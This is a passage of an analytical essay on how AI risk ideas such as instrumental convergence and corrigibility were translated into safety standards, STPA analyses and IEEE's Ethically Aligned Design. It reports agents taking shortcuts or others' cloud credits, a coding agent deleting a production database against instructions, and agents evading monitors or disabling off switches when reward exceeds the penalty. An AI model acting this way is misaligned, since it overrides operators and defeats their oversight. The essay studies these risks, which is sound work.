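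The same group is now working on IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, which covers interventions when a system shows "anomalous behavior". *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists it as forthcoming. Anomalous behaviour is a wider category than malfunction and could include an agent that collects credentials it doesn't need. But if Bostrom is right, acquiring resources is normal for a capable agent, so a monitor that looks only for unusual behaviour may have the wrong baseline.

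Safety engineers also consider harm that occurs without a breakdown. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that in the car industry, ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions and a separate standard, ISO 21448, with the safety of the intended function. According to *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on Chinese terms for safety and security, ISO 21448 covers unreasonable risks that arise without any system failure, from functional insufficiencies, performance limits or foreseeable misuse. A typical case is a camera that works as designed but cannot pick out a white lorry against a bright sky. This still doesn't quite match the original idea, because the camera lacks an ability it needs, while Omohundro's robot has all the ability it needs and an aim that conflicts with ours.

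### Degrees of loss of control

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, names two possible triggers for a loss of control: misalignment, in which a system's aims differ from those its developers intended, and "pure malfunction". It also finds that other industries use the phrase "loss of control" differently. Car regulators use it for a vehicle that swings off its driver's intended path, nuclear regulators for a missing radioactive source, and cybersecurity agencies for unauthorised access to personal data. According to the paper, no other sector has properly accounted for an agent that itself drives the loss.

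Their main contribution is a scale. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They then distinguished three degrees. Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. A scenario's position depends on its cost in dollars, d, according to the formula

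100 × log₁₀(d) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴).

Extinction, priced at about $550 trillion, scores 100 on the scale. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is at about $1.4 billion, which scores 62. That figure comes from the highest threshold the US government had used to mark a national-level event, adjusted for inflation.

The scale lets officials tell a nuisance from an emergency, which neither TS 8200's "out of control state" nor the usual definitions of loss of control do. It also shows how a demand for measurement can exclude part of an idea. The scale has two axes, severity and persistence, but Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both, so an event with a low economic cost but permanent effects has no place on the graph. They excluded human disempowerment because it was too uncertain for their method. The scale therefore omits one of the central fears in the original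 literature, a prosperous world in which people can never again overrule the machines, because nobody can estimate its cost. They do acknowledge this omission and the weaknesses of cost as a measure.

In their recommendations, Stix and colleagues likewise concentrate on factors outside the AI system, because researchers understand so little about how its capabilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control. These factors are where a company deploys the system, what resources and opportunities it has, and what it has permission to do. This is a strong example for defenders of translation, since limits on these factors help whatever the agent's goals are. Stix and colleagues also argue that pure malfunctions might cause a loss of control even if researchers solved alignment, which is a reason to value standards like IEEE 7009.

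In one incident they mention, a coding system wiped an entire production database although its user had explicitly told it to make no changes. Whether the system was controllable under TS 8200 depends on how control is defined. If the user's instruction counts as a control instruction, the system broke the standard's second condition. If the only control point is a stop button that nobody pressed, the system may have remained fully controllable.

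### Whether AI safety is a kind of engineering

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) raise the same worry about a whole field. They examine what they call the Engineering Conception, the view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. This must mean that research belongs to AI safety to the extent that it applies safety engineering's methods, such as hazard identification and risk analysis. If it meant only that both fields try to prevent harm, the word "engineering" would add nothing.

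Much AI safety research passes that test. Work on robustness estimates how reliable a component is, and work on misspecified rewards identifies hazards. But theoretical work on instrumental convergence fails it, as do attempts to estimate how much risk instrumental convergence creates, philosophical work on what alignment means, and proposals to license models by the computing power used to train them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think a good definition should explain why the field's central projects belong together and should help to reduce harm. They argue that the Engineering Conception does badly on both counts. It arbitrarily excludes central projects, and funders and governments that followed it would neglect useful work because of the methods it uses.

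They add that companies could use the narrower definition to claim a commitment to safety while ignoring theoretical or social research that matters for it, a practice usually called safety-washing. They think the research most at risk of neglect is on harms from autonomous agents, for which "no analogue exists in traditional safety engineering".

This gives the case against translation only limited support. Harding and Kirk-Giannini dispute a claim about what the whole field is, and a committee can write a standard for stop buttons without holding any view on that. They set aside the milder claim that lessons from safety engineering apply to AI. Their argument about harm compares three imagined research communities, so it gives a reason to expect safety-washing but does not measure it. They assert the lack of an analogue in one sentence, and a safety engineer might point to factory workers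 who tape down a guard to meet a quota, since those workers also pursue a goal competently and get around a control. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also reject the view that AI safety is mainly about catastrophic risks from future systems, and they suspect that work on such risks will not deserve priority.

### Standards for unsolved problems

Another objection is that some ideas reach committees before anyone knows how to implement them. A committee can write down good practice for lifts because engineers know how to build a safe lift. Nobody has shown how to build an agent that is both useful and fully corrigible, so no company could honestly claim to meet a clause that required corrigibility. A committee that wants a usable standard has to require something else or leave the subject out.

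Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) give this objection some support in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They observe that most AI risk management standards date from before general-purpose models and address narrow systems, and they find a notable lack of stable scientific consensus about the newer systems. They divide the open problems into those where experts lack a scientific or technical consensus, those where new practices conflict with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but do it badly. A committee is well placed to help with the last kind, but it can't create the scientific consensus that corrigibility clearly needs.

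Safety cases raise the same difficulty. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can address incentives directly if the developer has evidence about them. But *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) reports that there is no well-established method for writing one about a frontier model, and warns that safety cases for future advanced systems may need significant scientific breakthroughs. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) likewise find "significant ambiguity" about what to standardise for advanced AI, when to do it, and who should do it.

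This doesn't mean that committees should wait until the science is finished. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) weighs each candidate standard by its maturity as well as its importance, so that some can go ahead before others. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) favours standardising a shared taxonomy, partly because the process would bring together experts from industry, universities and government. The paper also notes that NIST has listed measurement methods, including shared practices for testing AI models, among the subjects that urgently need standards and are ready for them. If NIST is right, the tests that critics say are missing are among the best candidates for early standards.

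### Requirements that test tendencies

The best reply to this case is that a clause can require tests of how a system tends to behave as well as of its functions. A committee could require a developer to measure how often an agent departs from an authorised procedure when doing so would help with its task, and how that rate changes when the departure no longer helps. *Instrumental Choices* did roughly this with its office tasks. An auditor can check such a result, and it bears on the incentive much more directly than a timing test does.

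Lawmakers have already drafted language of this sort. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, counts it as loss of control when a system pursues goals its designers or operators did not intend, or "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms". The bill leaves others to work out how to detect this, but it shows that formal prose can refer to a system's goals.

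An agent that never misbehaves in testing may still misbehave in use. If an agent has probability p of misbehaving in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5 per cent gives p of about 3/n, the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible. Each model in *Instrumental Choices* had 168 runs, so a model that never took the shortcut could still have a true rate of nearly 1.8 per cent. At that rate, an agent that did a thousand such tasks a day would take about 18 shortcuts a day. A committee could ask for more trials, but the calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and running more of them would not show that they do.

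This is a serious limit for agents that might behave differently when they recognise a test. Harding and Kirk-Giannini report that many researchers expect behavioural evidence to be insufficient as models become more agentic, partly because of deception. These researchers hope that interpretability research, the study of a model's internal workings, will provide the missing evidence. TS 8200 could accommodate such evidence, since Clause 5.4 allows people to observe a system by analysing its parameters rather than its output. At present, tests of tendencies would probably catch many of the agents that a function test misses, but they could not establish that an agent has no incentive to resist.

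Defenders of translation can also point out that Thorstad and Tarsney have raised objections to the original thesis, so a committee that declined to write it into a requirement may have decided well. A stop button is useful whether or not Bostrom was right.

But a reader of TS 8200's definitions can't tell whether the standard's writers considered the disputed claim and rejected it or just left it out. Standards writers can avoid this ambiguity by stating their assumptions. IEEE 2846, according to *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, formalises what models for automated driving assume about how other road users may reasonably behave. An informative note in TS 8200 could similarly warn that a system may meet both conditions for controllability and still have reasons to avoid intervention. People could agree to that note without accepting Bostrom's argument, and anyone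 relying on a controllability test would know that it doesn't settle whether the system has such reasons.

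## The case that safety engineering improves on the ideas or can do without them

Both previous cases depend on judging an engineering document by how much of Omohundro's and Bostrom's thinking it keeps. Some safety engineers reject that test. They have their own theory of how complicated systems come to kill people, and they worked out much of it before Omohundro gave his talk. Some of them think this theory supplies what the AI risk ideas lack. Others want engineers to set extinction scenarios aside and deal with the harm that AI does now.

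### Accidents as failures of control

The theory comes largely from Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT. Engineers used to make machines safer mainly by making parts that broke less often. In *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, Leveson (2024) argues that this works less well now that systems are so complex and contain so much software, and that engineers should instead enforce constraints on how the whole system behaves. Under this theory, an accident happens when an important constraint goes unenforced. Leveson notes in the *STPA Handbook* that this can happen even if no part has failed.

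Thomas (2024), who teaches the method at MIT, gives the example of a spacecraft whose computer has to switch off the thruster at touchdown. The legs vibrate as they unfold, the sensors register the vibration as contact with the ground, and the computer switches off the thruster while the craft is still in the air. Every part might have passed its own test, but the computer's "process model", its representation of the state of the thing it controls, was wrong.

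Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for such accidents before they happen. They start by listing losses, which are outcomes the stakeholders will not accept, and hazards, which are system states that could lead to a loss if conditions were bad enough. They then draw the control structure, a diagram showing which people or components give commands to which others and what feedback they receive. For each command, they ask how it could be unsafe. A controller might fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time, or continue it for too long or too briefly. Finally, they work out why each of these "unsafe control actions" might occur and record the reasons as loss scenarios.

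"Loss" in STPA is a broader term than "harm" in ISO/IEC Guide 51, so an analyst's list of losses can include a future in which healthy, prosperous people can never overrule their machines.

### A coding agent under STPA

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied the method to an AI company that lets a coding agent work on its own software. They built this generic company from what real developers have published. Their losses include losing human control over the company's infrastructure or code, and their hazards include safeguards that don't match what the model can do. In their control structure, an oversight team and a software engineer give commands to the agent, which acts on the codebase.

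The oversight team can shut down a running copy of the agent. Carlucci and colleagues single out the case where the team acts too late. The other three examples below are invented to fill out the list.

| How the kill command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The team leaves the agent running while it loosens the rules on who can approve code |
| Somebody gives it when it does harm | The team kills the agent halfway through moving a database, which corrupts the records |
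| It comes at the wrong time | The team kills the agent after it has already produced harmful output |
| It lasts for the wrong time | The team restarts the agent before anyone knows what went wrong |

The late command has at least two possible causes. The warning may sit in a queue, or the team may see the problem at once and then wait for somebody to approve the shutdown. For the command to help, the company needs

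time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is done.

Carlucci and colleagues found a monitoring delay of 30 minutes in the public material. An agent making one change a minute would make 30 changes before anyone could react, however well the kill switch worked.

These unsafe control actions could include what the agent does in pursuit of an instrumental goal, but not the goal itself, because a goal isn't a command. The agent is itself a controller of the codebase, so an analyst could list "the agent widens its own access rights" as unsafe without asking why it might do so. The analyst could consider the goal only at the last step, as one possible reason for the action.

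*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, by Steve Barrett and colleagues, lists instrumental goals, along with agency and deception, among the characteristics that could lead an AI system to ignore its controller. In the paper's sample entry, about a kill switch, the system complies only when complying doesn't interfere with its own goals. This is very close to Omohundro's chess robot.

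But an analyst has to know the idea already to write that entry. The four steps show where to look for causes, and someone who had never heard of instrumental convergence might well list only the queue and the slow approval. Barrett and colleagues reviewed the literature on AI loss of control before writing their table, which they supply as a set of prompts for finding such causes. Used this way, STPA depends on the older idea and makes it more useful by tying it to a particular command in a particular system.

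Carlucci and colleagues also found problems that nobody would derive from instrumental convergence and that don't require an AI system with goals of its own. They applied a related method to developers' published safety frameworks and found a named authority that could widen a model's deployment but none that could narrow it. They also point out that a human reviewer usually reads the agent's explanation of its code before or alongside the code, and so tends to check the code against the explanation. If one policy team sets the rules for the sandbox, the code review and the monitoring, all three can loosen together under the same pressure to get work done.

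Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that any of these problems occur in practice. For example, a company may have someone who can narrow deployment but not have said so publicly. The researchers also accept that other analysts would draw a different diagram and find different hazards.

### Rules enforced outside the agent

An analysis like this is more useful if somebody can enforce its conclusions. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, show how that might work for an agent that resolves calendar clashes and emails the people affected. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals what the appointment is for in its email to colleagues.

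The analysts list everyone with a stake in the system and what each values, then define a loss as the violation of one of those values. For example, the user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. From this they derive a requirement that emails contain only essential details, and then a rule, precise enough for a computer to check, that no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. A separate program would intercept each outgoing email and block any that breaks the rule. Other rules could force the agent to take a step, let it act freely, or make it ask the user.

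Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a logical model of the system. Without the rules, their software quickly found sequences of actions that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none among the sequences it searched, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people. This is a fairly strong reply to the complaint that engineering tests don't account for incentives, because the rules stop an agent from leaking data whether on purpose or by mistake.

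The reply has limits. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the intercepting program, and the rules work only if somebody has labelled the data correctly. The agent must also be unable to alter or bypass the program, which is easier to ensure for a calendar assistant than for a coding agent with access to the company's infrastructure. The researchers chose an agent with one job because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for an agent that can do almost anything.

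### The charge that AI safety is stuck in technical terms

Roel Dobbe, a system safety researcher at Delft University of Technology, regards that last difficulty as decisive. His *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responded to the first full International AI Safety Report within about a week of its publication. The report's 96 experts had concluded that the best technical methods for reducing risk still have serious limitations and don't offer the kind of guarantees found in other safety-critical fields. This did not surprise Dobbe, because the experts had mostly looked for safety in the model, and he thinks it belongs to the whole system of models, software, people and procedures.

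He mainly criticizes the field for confusing safety with reliability. A face recognition system can work perfectly and still help a government persecute a minority, so a reliable component is not enough for safety. It isn't always necessary either, since airlines fly safely using weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong, because pilots get fresh measurements on the way and train for surprises.

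An AI risk researcher would object to the comparison with forecasts. A wrong forecast doesn't stop the pilot from looking out of the window, but if Bostrom is right, a capable agent with the wrong goal might interfere with the checks that make an unreliable component tolerable. The goal inside the model would then matter to the safety of the whole system. Dobbe doesn't address this objection because he chose to discuss how the report frames safety, not its individual risks. He does acknowledge that the report recommends system safety methods, but complains that the executive summary leaves this recommendation out.

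He still calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, because nobody can say what a system is safe for until they know where people will use it, and because more general systems are more complex and bring more hazards. For many safety-critical jobs, he would use a simpler model or something other than AI. His argument assumes nothing about superintelligence, and a company that followed his advice would give up more than most standards require.

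Other engineers have made the same basic point. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that attention has moved from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" and should move back. Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, came back from an MIT workshop on Leveson's methods with the slogan "Stop waiting for AI to be safe. Start building systems that are" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

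Engineering ideas can also improve tests of the model itself. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. It used a grid from risk management that sorts risks by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them. Of the benchmarks, 170 tested for risks that people already know and understand. Another 33 looked for new forms of anticipated risks, five covered problems that researchers have documented elsewhere but safety testers tend to neglect, and two searched for complete surprises.

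Yu and colleagues also took the practice of grading outcomes by severity from probabilistic risk assessment, and found that only 36 of the benchmarks did so. They took from measurement theory the question of whether a score tracks the thing it stands for. Halving a model's toxicity score, for example, does not necessarily halve the harm the model does. They say the right methods can uncover surprises that include "emergent goal-seeking", so engineers who followed their advice would test more for the behaviour that Omohundro predicted.

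### Whether anyone can constrain the process

AI risk researchers turned to safety engineering early on. Around 2012, Yampolskiy and Fox proposed a new field called "AI Safety Engineering" in their paper *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*. Parts of the proposal would look familiar to an engineer, such as a protocol for keeping an AI system in a sealed environment and asking it only safe questions, which a panel of trained safety engineers would review beforehand.

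Suppose a scientist has devised two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to test, and asks an AI system which to try first. A choice between two options leaves little room for a hidden message, and the system cannot have planted anything in cures it didn't design. A wrong answer would delay the cure by three years.

Yampolskiy and Fox still considered confinement a stopgap, because an AI system much more intelligent than its guards could talk its way out or escape through a channel nobody had thought of. They wrote that "simple constraints on behavior have no value" against a system clever enough to bypass them. They wanted a way to give a machine goals that serve human values and to prove that it would keep those goals as it improved itself. Their programme, which they called safety engineering, therefore rejects Leveson's central recommendation, at least for superhuman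 machines.

The most serious objection to system safety is that very advanced AI might be uncontrollable. An STPA diagram has a controller at the top, and the analysis is useful only if that controller can constrain what lies below. Barrett and colleagues concede that nobody could build an effective control structure for an uncontrollable AI. They suggest the analysis would still have some value, because it might show the designers that they shouldn't build the system. They leave open whether their framework applies to such systems at all.

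Barrett and colleagues also offer a more hopeful comparison, with a chief executive, who controls an organisation of thousands of people that together know far more than the chief executive does. Analysts have used STPA on such organisations. The comparison holds up to a point, because employees can deceive their managers and companies have found ways to cope with that. But employees work at human speed, and most of them don't want the same thing. Barrett and colleagues accept that AI systems may differ in speed, in how hard they pursue an objective, and in how far their deception could scale.

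A similar assumption limits the method Carlucci and colleagues used to find the loosening rules and the anchored reviewers. It treats variation in a system's work as the result of people and machines doing their best in imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues say this would no longer hold if an agent adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring. System safety offers more practical help than Bostrom's paper does with agents that people can still stop. For the agents Bostrom had most in mind, engineers can use it to specify what a controller would have to do, but nobody knows whether a controller could do it.

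### Setting extinction aside

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, go further than Dobbe. They criticise the assumption that AI is so alien that people must reinvent safety, and cite Bostrom among those who make it. They refuse to discuss AI as if it were a disaster in its own right, or the dangers of inventions that don't exist yet. They object most when such talk distracts people from real systems.

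Kroll and colleagues base their case on the history of disasters. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 that cold could make its rubber seals fail, but the organisation did not put that knowledge together and act on it. Kroll and colleagues see the same conditions in technology companies today, including constant rush, a culture of "no bad news" and safety rituals that nobody has shown to work.

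Their AI example is a model that allocated extra care to patients in the United States. Its developers used the cost of past treatment as a stand-in for how ill people were. Black patients had less money spent on them than other patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though the developers had been looking out for bias. The harm was large, and no theory of superintelligence would have helped to prevent it. But specification gaming also begins with a stand-in that doesn't match what people want. Researchers who fear that a more capable system would pursue a bad stand-in more effectively are worried about a related mistake.

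A research review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh lends some support to the view that AI safety is mostly ordinary engineering. They found 2,783 candidate papers by searching two academic databases and following citations from 11 influential papers. After reading them, they kept 383 and sorted these by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, followed by poor monitoring, badly specified systems, weak enforcement of control, unsafe exploration, attacks on models and changing data. The few papers on superintelligence fell into the smallest group, on undesirable behaviour.

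They conclude that AI safety grew out of older work on making technology safe. They worry that equating it with extinction risk will drive away researchers who don't share that concern and give sceptics a reason to resist safety measures altogether. They don't ask anyone to stop studying existential risk.

Their search covered only papers containing a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". "Robust" is a standard term in work on noisy data, which probably helped make that group the largest. They also put papers on agents with misaligned goals in the group for weak enforcement of control, so the smallest group leaves out some work that AI risk researchers would count as theirs. Even an accurate count of papers on a risk would be a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

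Professional bodies have put the case for setting extinction aside much more bluntly. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, is the British professional body for computing. In July 2023 it published an open letter, *The future of AI*, which begins "AI is not an existential threat to humanity". Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,370 signatories, including company founders and academics. BCS wrote and circulated the letter to counter "AI doom", and its chief executive, Rashik Parmar, said it showed that the British technology community didn't believe in a "nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords", as the BBC reported in *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good*.

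Research Live's *AI a 'transformational force' not a threat, claims BCS letter* reports that the letter came a few months after another open letter had called for a pause in AI development, which BCS thought unrealistic. BCS asked instead for professional and technical standards for people in AI roles, backed by a code of conduct, international cooperation and properly funded regulation. Another BCS article from 2023, cited by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, reported that technology professionals wanted the prime minister to put ethics first at that year's AI safety summit. Not all professional bodies take this position, since IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, published some years earlier, refers to Omohundro and Bostrom.

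The letter is weak evidence about the risk itself. It is one paragraph long and gives no argument for its opening claim. The signatories chose to sign, so their number is a poor measure of opinion in the profession. BCS also attached a condition, writing that AI will be a force for good "if we get critical decisions about its development and use right". Omohundro likewise thought that people could counteract the drives he described, so the two sides agree more about the role of human choices than the phrase "evil robot overlords" suggests.

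The claim that such risks are remote was also easier to make in July 2023. By 2026, Carlucci and colleagues treated it as normal for an AI company to let agents write code for its own systems and have automated monitors review sessions afterwards. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including loss of control. Agents have already leaked private data and, in tests, taken resources that belonged to someone else. None of this makes extinction likely, and a leaked file is far from a machine that nobody can stop. But there are now agents that have wide access and some autonomy and occasionally get around rules, so Kroll and colleagues' own approach gives engineers reason to analyse them.

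Their history of disasters supports the same conclusion. Kroll and colleagues list limited imagination about what could go wrong among the reasons organisations underestimate risk, and they want companies to reward the "curmudgeons" who keep raising awkward possibilities. A company that followed this advice would find it hard to justify ruling out any of those possibilities in advance.

Their complaint about attention is stronger. A safety team has limited time, and a bad proxy for patients' needs harms them whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence. How much this counts against work on extinction depends on how often the two kinds of work compete for that time. Some of the measures in this section serve both purposes, such as naming a person who can narrow an agent's deployment, but proving that a machine would keep its goals while it rewrites itself would do little for those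 patients.

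## Instrumental convergence in the IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design, 2016 to 2019

*Ethically Aligned Design* is the best-documented case in the debate over what happens to a claim when engineers redraft it, because IEEE published three versions in under three years. In the first, from December 2016, a committee stated the instrumental convergence thesis and cited Omohundro and Bostrom. A year later the committee kept the thesis but changed some wording. The 2019 edition has no chapter on the subject.

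None of these documents is an IEEE standard, so no company can claim conformity with them. Volunteers wrote them for a programme called the IEEE Global Initiative, and IEEE published the first two as requests for public comment. In version 2, IEEE warned that the recommendations "do not represent a position or the views of IEEE", only the informed opinions of committee members. The initiative still wanted to influence standards and expected some of the material to enter IEEE's formal processes.

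### The committee and its claim

More than a hundred people contributed to the first version of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), working in eight committees that each wrote a section. One committee covered the "safety and beneficence" of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work, and superintelligence would far outdo them. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Our Shared Future*, anyone could join a committee, and the committees chose their own topics. The section is therefore evidence that some volunteers wanted to write about AGI, but it doesn't show that electrical engineers in general were worried about it.

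Malo Bourgon and Richard Mallah chaired the committee. Bourgon worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as did Soares and Fallenstein when they wrote *Corrigibility*. Mallah worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology. People from the community that had produced the ideas were therefore speaking for themselves inside an engineering body, unlike the fishermen in Callon's study, who later disagreed with the scallop researchers who had spoken for them. A claim probably has a better chance than usual of surviving under those conditions.

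The committee reported an argument by Bostrom and Omohundro that "sufficiently capable AI systems" will probably adopt "convergent instrumental subgoals", such as acquiring resources and preserving themselves, unless their objective function (the formula a system tries to maximise) explicitly discourages it. This summary keeps both of Omohundro's conditions, that the system is highly capable and that its objective function doesn't explicitly discourage these subgoals. The committee was also careful to present the thesis as something others "have argued".

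Ethically Aligned Design did not explain why agents with different goals should converge on the same subgoals, so a reader has to follow the references to find out. The sentence about these subgoals also appears in a paragraph on systems whose objective function is wrong or imprecise, so an engineer could easily conclude that instrumental goals result from sloppy specification. Omohundro's chess robot has a perfectly clear objective, but it resists shutdown because that objective leaves out everything else its owners care about.

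The committee thought these problems would probably be worse in more capable systems, and some arithmetic with an invented agent gives one reason. Suppose the objective function subtracts c points if the agent disables its off switch. The agent expects to earn V points if it keeps running and nothing if somebody turns it off, which will certainly happen unless it interferes. It then interferes whenever

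V − c > 0.

If the penalty for disabling the switch is 100, an agent that expects to earn 60 leaves the switch alone. A successor that does the same job better and expects to earn 300 disables it, even though the penalty is unchanged.

### What the committee recommended

The committee recommended that every AI research team aim to contribute to research on concrete safety problems, make systems' reasoning understandable to their operators, build secure environments for testing, and ensure that systems fail gracefully. It also recommended making systems corrigible "in the sense of Soares et al.", which it explained as meaning that operators can shut down and modify a system, and that the system helps them do so or at least does not resist.

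That explanation covers only the first of the four requirements in *Corrigibility*, so a reader would have to look up the other three. It is also odd that teams should "contribute to" research on safety problems and "work to" achieve the next three aims, but "ensure" corrigibility, the one property for which Soares and colleagues had found no satisfactory design. The wording did little harm in a discussion document that presented all five as goals to pursue, but would have been unworkable as a "shall" clause in a standard.

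The passage on restraints is probably more useful to an engineer. A "box" is a sealed environment for running an AI system, and a tripwire is a check that raises an alarm or halts the system when it behaves suspiciously. The committee wanted teams to use such precautions, but as "fail-safes rather than as a first line of defense". If everything goes to plan, a system shouldn't need them. A system with strong incentives to manipulate its operators, and which is stopped only by limits on its actions, "is not safe by design".

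Soares and colleagues made the same argument with their toaster example, and it agrees with the ranking of safety measures in ISO/IEC Guide 51. In this case, an idea from AI risk research fitted an existing engineering rule without losing any of its meaning, which is good evidence for those who defend translating such ideas into engineering terms.

The committee used an example from software to explain why safety is hard to add later. The designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start, partly to save memory. A careless program can therefore write past the end of the space it has for the text, and attackers still exploit this flaw. AI teams may likewise find an early design choice very hard to undo. The analogy illustrates the danger of delay well, but it fits instrumental convergence less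 well because text has no goals that would lead it to evade a programmer's checks.

For projects on very capable systems, the committee wanted review boards of impartial experts, and cited Yampolskiy and Fox on how such boards might work. The board and the researchers would agree in advance which events would trigger a special review, such as a system dramatically exceeding expectations, improving itself rapidly or failing to be corrigible. This makes a general fear part of a project plan and gives somebody responsibility for acting on it. The committee didn't explain how a board would recognise a failure of corrigibility in a system that could hide it.

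### The rewording in version 2

By December 2017 the initiative had several hundred participants and had added five sections. The AGI committee kept its claim about convergent subgoals but changed two phrases in it and explained a third in its recommendations.

| Point | Version 1 (2016) | Version 2 (2017) | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that would adopt the subgoals | "sufficiently capable AI systems" | "AGI systems" | Depends on a category instead of a degree |
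| What has to discourage the subgoals | "the objective function" | How "the system is designed" | Allows more kinds of remedy |
| Failing gracefully | No explanation | Safe shutdown | Easier to test, but assumes the system will shut down |

The first change matters even in a chapter about AGI, because capability comes in degrees. An engineer reading version 1 could ask whether a particular system was capable enough to cause concern, but under version 2 the engineer has to ask whether it counts as AGI. A literal reader could therefore exclude Omohundro's robot, the original example, because it only plays chess. It is also unclear whether version 2 covers the models in *Instrumental Choices* that took another team's cloud credits, since people disagree about whether today's models are AGI.

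IEEE volunteers later complained about the term AGI. In *AI Horizon Scanning*, a white paper for a different IEEE project, Tambouratzis, Cortês and Liddle (2024) pointed out that human intelligence has no uniform definition, so anyone who says a model has reached AGI should specify which definition they mean. If a warning applies only to AGI, a developer can avoid it by denying that its product is AGI. This is a case of narrowing, though "sufficiently capable" was also imprecise.

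The second change improves the claim. Developers of today's language models choose a training process rather than writing down the models' goals, and any goals develop during training. A remedy confined to the objective function would cover only part of what the developers control, while "designed" can also cover the training data, the tools an agent may use and the people who supervise it. The new wording is closer to Omohundro's condition, "unless explicitly counteracted", and would suit a system safety engineer like Dobbe. It is also looser, because a reader could count a box or a tripwire as part of the design and so rely on the restraints that the committee had called fail-safes in version 1.

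In version 1, the committee wanted systems to fail gracefully when they met hostile inputs, unfamiliar data or an "unexpected rapid capability gain". Explaining this aim as safe shutdown makes it easier to test and brings it close to the fail-safe design of IEEE 7009. But shutdown is a dependable fallback only if the system has no reason to prevent it. An agent that suddenly became more capable would have more to lose from shutdown, like the successor in the example above. Safe shutdown is therefore more dependable for bad inputs than for a rapid capability gain, which is the situation closest to the original thesis.

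Many readers would have seen only the executive summary of version 2, where IEEE put the word "Alleged" before "Artificial General Intelligence" and attributed the claim that such systems are especially dangerous to "some theories". The initiative also wrote of the "alleged potential" of machines to act autonomously, so it was not singling out the AGI committee. The summary makes one very strong claim, that some designs for AGI probably cannot "be aligned with human interests". The hedging lowers readers' confidence in that claim without changing it. But neither this summary nor version 1's mentions resources or self-preservation, and omitting this mechanism does more damage than the hedging because readers can no longer work out which systems to worry about or what to test for.

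At the same time, the initiative replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "autonomous and intelligent systems". According to an outline on the website Explore AI Ethics (2017), it considered the older term unnecessary for technologies "meant to extend our human intelligence" or for use in robots. The initiative wanted to cover as many fields as possible. But a tool that extends somebody's intelligence serves that person's goals, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom were writing about systems that pursue their own goals.

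### The missing chapter

All the committees' proposals in the first two versions were "candidate recommendations". For the final version, the initiative planned to have the committees vote on which candidates to adopt, under a procedure based on IEEE's consensus rules. It also planned to consider public comments, which IEEE posted unedited in *EADv2 Feedback*. A vote to adopt the AGI committee's candidates would have endorsed its advice to research teams, but not necessarily the thesis behind that advice.

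The First Edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* came out in 2019 with eleven chapters, none of them on AGI. In the acknowledgements, the initiative thanked the committees on AGI, autonomous weapons and extended reality (which includes virtual worlds), whose chapters it could not include "for timing reasons". It said the chapters could appear later, in *Ethically Aligned Design* or elsewhere, once they had completed their review and IEEE had accepted them. It isn't clear whether IEEE ever published the AGI chapter, or whether Bourgon, Mallah or anyone else involved has publicly explained the delay.

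In version 2, the initiative had grouped four subjects under "Future Technology Concerns": autonomous weapons, AGI, mixed reality (later called extended reality) and affective computing, which deals with machines that recognise or imitate emotion. Only affective computing has a chapter in the First Edition, so AGI was not the only subject to drop out. This pattern doesn't show why the initiative made the change. Mallah was on its executive committee at the time.

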